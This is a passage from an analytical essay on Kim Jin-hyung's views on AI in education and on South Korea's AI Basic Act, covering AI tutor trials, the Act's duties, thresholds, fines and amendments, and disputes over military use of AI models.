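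Kim takes his examples of suitable problems from climate policy. Google's Green Light project uses driving data from its maps to suggest better timing for traffic lights, such as a red phase a few seconds shorter. Kim reports that this cuts stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10% at those junctions. The work requires a model of the traffic, which a chatbot's fluent advice cannot replace, so Kim wants students to combine language models with simulation.

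A small version of his exercise on urban heat shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a chatbot has named green space, heat loss to the countryside and air movement between districts as the main factors. A student models a city centre with 20% green space and a suburb with 60%. Let u and v be the number of degrees by which the centre and the suburb are warmer than the countryside. A district without any green space gains 1 degree an hour, and green space lowers this gain in proportion. Each hour, a district loses 20% of its extra warmth to the countryside, and 10% of the difference between the two districts passes from the warmer to the cooler. The hourly changes are:

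- Centre: 0.8 − 0.2u − 0.1(u − v)
- Suburb: 0.4 − 0.2v + 0.1(u − v)

The temperatures settle when both changes are zero, at u = 3.5 and v = 2.5. If the city doubles the green space in the centre to 40%, the centre's gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the temperatures settle at 2.75 and 2.25. The new parks cool the centre by 0.75 degrees and the suburb, which has no new parks, by 0.25 degrees.

The result depends on the rates, which are all invented. If the districts lose 40% of their extra warmth to the countryside each hour instead of 20%, the same parks cool the centre by only about 0.4 degrees. A chatbot can write an equally persuasive policy proposal with either rate. The student has to find measurements that show which rate is realistic, and then judge whether the cooling is worth the land. A professor who grades only the proposal will miss this work, so Kim has a strong case for grading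 the reasoning.

Assessing how students reached an answer also takes a lot of professors' time. A chatbot can write a plausible account of the reasoning, just as it can write the answer, so professors would probably have to question students in person. The universities that train AI specialists are already short of teachers.

### What the tutor trials test

Kim also wants students to use AI as a learning partner, and three randomised trials that appeared in 2026 tested a version of this idea. In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

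Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from the platform without the tutor. Students rarely used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether they will use one than of how much they learn when they do.

The least favourable result comes from the setting closest to Kim's. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university, with 30 instructors taking part. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

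Kim could reply that final grades often reward the memorising and routine calculation that he expects to lose value. That is only a partial defence, because a student who has learned less of a subject will find it harder to notice a chatbot's mistakes in it, and Kim's whole plan depends on students catching them. Liu and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that access to AI helps by itself. The better result in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, fits Kim's view that the teacher's design matters, but the pupils, subjects and countries differ too much for a direct comparison.

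None of the trials tested Kim's main proposals. A tutor helps students with material a teacher has chosen, while Kim wants students to define the problem themselves, check the output and defend their reasoning. A fairer test would give two groups of students the same AI tools but grade only one group on reasoning. Both groups would then be given an unfamiliar problem and an AI answer with a serious mistake.

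KAIST's new curriculum includes a safeguard that Kim's proposals lack. Its first level teaches students to think without AI, the second to use it, and the third to design and lead it. *'Beyond Now' 외친 배충식 KAIST 총장 "AI에 지배당해선 안 돼"* (Jung, 2026) reports that the university's president, Bae Choong-sik, wants students in basic science and the humanities to write, discuss and present on their own first. Kim would build AI into all of a student's education. Given Liu and colleagues' findings, starting without AI seems more cautious, particularly for first-year students who do not yet know enough to correct a chatbot.

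## The AI Basic Act and the balance between regulation and promotion

Searches found no statement by Kim on the AI Basic Act or its drafts. His "kingdom of regulation" remarks date from April 2019. In his 2026 lecture, he mentions regulation only as a climate measure, alongside carbon taxes. But he also asks how much authority people should give AI and who answers for the result, two questions the Act has to address.

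### Authority and responsibility

Kim raises the question of governance at the second of his three stages, the agent. He says that tools make work faster, while agents change its structure, with the person as manager and the agent as executor. An organisation then has to decide how much authority the agent should have, but Kim doesn't propose a limit or say who should set one. At the third stage, the companion, he expects people to redefine human value in terms of creativity, empathy and ethical responsibility.

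Kim tells chatbot users that judging facts, ethics and values is their job, and he applies the same rule to government. He expects "deep research" agents, which gather sources and write long reports, to help officials by speeding up early research and showing where the evidence conflicts. But he warns officials against trusting the reports too much, and says the human decision-maker bears the final responsibility.

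This rule gets harder to follow as an agent does more. If an agent prepares 300 decisions a day for one official, the official has 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The official could approve each decision in that time but could rarely read the evidence for it, so the checking would be mostly a formality even though the official would still be responsible.

### Claude, ChatGPT and the US military

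Kim's most serious example of delegated authority is war. He says that when Anthropic kept its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". He mentions reports that the military used Claude anyway in operations involving Iran in February 2026, including for battle management and real-time strikes. According to Kim, Claude was the only AI model running on classified networks, through Anthropic's partner Palantir. His account leaves these details unconfirmed because he doesn't name the reports.

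According to Kim, OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its terms. ChatGPT became available to three million people on the defence department's GenAI.mil platform, and OpenAI agreed to work in classified settings on condition that humans make the decisions.

These details make the conflict Kim sees between ethics and security less clear. He says OpenAI's safeguards also rule out mass surveillance and killing without human control, so they are close to the limits Anthropic insisted on. The dispute may therefore have been about who could interpret or lift the limits. Kim also traces Anthropic's ban to Constitutional AI, but that is a method of training a model on written principles. A ban on certain uses is a condition a company sets for its customers, and it can apply however the company trained the model.

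The AI Basic Act would not settle such a dispute in Korea, because it excludes defence and national security. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided to prioritise a separate law for these areas, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Until such a law exists, a Korean company in Anthropic's position would have to rely mainly on its contract.

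### What the Act promotes

Much of the Act aims to build an industry. According to Shin & Kim, the science minister must draw up a plan every three years to promote AI and national competitiveness, and the government can support research, technical standards and the adoption of AI. When the Assembly passed the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) also listed support for training data and AI data centres. Seungmin Helen Lee writes for the Stimson Center that legislators describe 80 to 90% of the Act as promotion. The share of the text is a poor measure of balance, though, because a single costly duty can matter more to a company than several provisions offering support.

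The government has set up some of the bodies the Act calls for faster than others. The AI safety institute opened before the Act passed, and the strategy committee began work in September 2025. But by July 2026 the ministry had not set up the planned AI policy centre, according to the Stimson Center.

### What companies must do

The duties fall on companies that develop AI and on companies that use another developer's AI to offer a product or service. People and organisations that merely receive the product are "users" and have no duties. The duties add up, so a company that builds its own generative AI to assess loan applications has to meet the rules for both generative and high-impact AI. Shin & Kim set out the main ones:

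| AI covered | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact and generative | Tell users in advance that the product relies on such AI | 31 |
| Generative | Label the output as AI-made | 31 |
| High-impact | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records for five years | 33–35 |
| High-performance | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the minister | 32 |

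A company can mark ordinary output with a watermark that only machines can read, but it must label a deepfake so that people clearly notice the label. The company is exempt from some or all of these transparency duties if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

A foreign company without an office in Korea must also appoint a local representative if, in the previous year, its revenue was at least 1 trillion won, its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or those services averaged a million Korean users a day over the last three months.

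High-performance AI has to meet three conditions. Its developer must have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it, it must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights. Shin & Kim make clear that the figure is the total for training, although the Stimson Center treats it as a number of operations per second.

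At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Performing that many operations in one second would take 250 billion chips. The whole budget of the government's model competition might buy 4,000 GPUs, which at the same speed would get about halfway to the total in a year. The rule would therefore affect the largest foreign developers long before a Korean team with that many GPUs.

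The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about the AI or to appoint a required representative. If a company fails to label its output or neglects the safety measures for high-impact AI, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and can fine it if it disobeys.

### A retinal scan under the Act

A good test case in Kim's lecture is Google's AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. He says Google trained it on data from 140,000 patients and that in 2022 it did better than the average of a group of eye specialists. In his headline, he writes that it overwhelmed specialists with 20 years of experience, but beating the average doesn't show that. He hopes smartphones will bring this kind of diagnosis to remote areas.

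Suppose a company offers a similar tool to Korean clinics. Yoon Hyun-sung (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, lists medicine, energy and transport among the high-impact fields. A missed diagnosis can blind a patient, so the tool very probably counts as high-impact if it decides who sees a specialist. This is less certain if a specialist examines every image anyway. The ministry considers how widely a system is used, how severe and frequent the risks are, and the specifics of the application.

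The company has to check the tool's status before launch, and can send the ministry a description of the service and ask for confirmation. If the tool is high-impact, the company must tell the clinics that it relies on such AI. It then needs:

- a plan for managing risks, such as blurred photographs or patients unlike those in the training data
- a way to explain the results
- a plan for protecting users
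- people who supervise the system
- documents showing that it has taken these steps, which it must keep for five years

The company must publish the main points of the risk and explanation plans, the user protection measures, and the supervisors' names and contact details, but it may leave out trade secrets. It can also choose to assess the tool's effects on basic rights. Public bodies give preference to assessed products, so this could help the company sell to public hospitals. Rules on medical devices and personal data still apply.

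The tool doesn't have to label its results as AI-made, because it classifies images rather than generating them. It is also far too small to count as high-performance under the Act. If training takes 10¹² operations per image, with two images per patient and a hundred passes through the data, the total is 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Because a system this small can still do serious harm, the Act needs a category based on use as well as one based on computing power.

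Human oversight is the hardest duty to make effective. If clinics screen 10,000 people with diabetes, 1,000 of whom have the disease being screened for, and the tool is right about 90% of both the sick and the healthy, it will find 900 cases, miss 100 and raise 900 false alarms. A specialist who reviews only the positive results can remove the false alarms but will not see the 100 patients the tool missed. The company would also need a specialist to check a sample of the negative results.

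This is also a problem for Kim's view of responsibility. He thinks the tool is most useful where there are no eye specialists, but in those places the person responsible for the decision is least able to correct it. The company can test the tool on thousands of images before selling it, while a general practitioner in a remote clinic sees only a few patients at a time.

### Enforcement and amendments

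For now, the company would face little risk of punishment. When the Act took effect, the ministry suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later. It still allows investigations in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations. It also opened a support desk to help companies comply.

Legislators had started changing the Act before it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists a version promulgated on 20 January. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described growing support for debating amendments as soon as the Act came into force, because its drafters had not fully understood how fast AI would develop or how each industry would use it. Since 21 July, public institutions have had to consider AI products first when buying,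 and vulnerable groups can receive support, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that legislators introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Some would loosen regulation and others would extend it. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would treat AI as high-impact if it strongly influences how employers assign and manage workers. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. All nine bills were still pending in early August.

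On 13 October, Newspim reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) that a further amendment to the AI Basic Act had passed. It requires projects that build AI training data with government support to share the data through AI Hub, a public platform. This fits Kim's 2023 emphasis on data and open resources.

In November the strategy committee tried to bring order to the many proposals. By its count, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties instead of adding more. It makes an exception where misuse of AI threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. It also set up a task force to propose ten measures by June 2027 to prepare for superintelligence.

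### The case that the Act regulates too much

Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, criticise the Act's regulatory part in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). They admire its promotion measures, especially those on data, industrial clusters, training and international expansion, and think other countries could copy them. But they argue that the Act gets the risks of AI wrong. In their view, its definition of AI is too broad, and its computing threshold, labelling rules and high-impact category produce reports without making companies more accountable.

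The computing threshold is the easiest of these to criticize. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations avoids the duties even if it is more capable than one just above. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training, although Kim says that letting a model reason in steps improves its answers. Training methods also keep improving, and the Center for Free Enterprise (2025) notes in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a high-performance model at low cost.

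Defenders can reply that the threshold is easy to apply as a first filter, because a company knows how much total computation a model used before anyone has measured what the model can do. The other two conditions should exclude large but harmless systems. That answers the complaint that the rule covers too much, but the rule still does not cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

For small companies, the more immediate worry is compliance. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, before the Act took effect, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. The survey measured readiness, not cost, but paperwork is a greater burden for a small company. If compliance takes one employee who costs 80 million won a year, that is 8% of revenue for a company with revenue of 1 billion won and 0.008% for one with 1 trillion won.

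The Act's critics disagree about whether it should treat smaller companies differently. ITIF objects to rules that put smaller companies first, because it thinks Korea needs large firms to compete globally. According to the Stimson Center, other critics object that the duties are the same for companies of every size. The government could address both objections by reducing paperwork for low-risk products from companies of any size. Size alone is a bad reason for an exemption, because a two-person company's retinal tool can miss as many cases as Google's.

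### The case that it protects too little

Civil society groups also complain that the Act focuses on documents. A company could complete every plan for its retinal tool and still sell a tool that misses many cases, because none of the listed measures sets a minimum accuracy. South Korea's human rights commission has warned that the unclear decree will probably leave gaps and loopholes.

The Act's duties also do little for people harmed by AI they never used. The Stimson Center gives the example of xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act requires a label on such an image, but a label doesn't undo the harm to the person in it. The Stimson Center adds that xAI could be fined for omitting the label, though according to Shin & Kim, the ministry would first have to order a correction.

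The reply is that other laws cover many of these cases. Creating a sexual deepfake to distribute it can bring up to five years in prison or a fine of about 50 million won. Yang points out that the personal data law gives people rights to consent and to information when AI processes their data. Relying on several laws can work, but someone harmed by AI has to find out which one applies, and a new kind of harm may not be covered by any of them.

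The size of the fines is harder to defend. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in the maximum fine of 30 million won in about 16 minutes. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, roughly 2,000 times as much, although it applies only to prohibited practices. An order to change a product can cost a company far more than the Korean fine, so the Korean Act's strength will depend on how often the ministry issues such orders.

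### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about whether a regulator can define risk before people use a system. Seungmin Helen Lee wants the ministry to work with specialists in each sector and define high-impact AI by its use. That is practical for a retinal tool, which has one purpose, but much harder for a language model that can translate, write code and give medical advice. Kim's view that new abilities are hard to predict supports testing finished models as well as classifying them in advance. Yoon reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed outside safety checks whenever a model reaches a certain level of ability. These checks would measure danger more directly than counting operations does, but someone would have to design tests that developers can't easily game.

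In his 2019 slides, Kim expresses sympathy for new businesses that regulation keeps out of the market but does not address the cost of paperwork for small companies already in it. He hasn't said whether he would accept the Act's duties in exchange for its support.

Kim says the most about user judgement, but he was advising people on how to use AI and never claimed that users' care should replace companies' duties. His advice works best for people who chose the tool, know the subject and have time to check the output. When Bard wrote that Kim had died, he could spot the mistake at once, but a stranger asking about him would have had little reason to doubt it. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may never see its output.

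A bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party introduced on 25 June 2026 would require companies to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would give companies part of the task of drawing the line that Kim Jin-hyung left open, including deciding where it should be.
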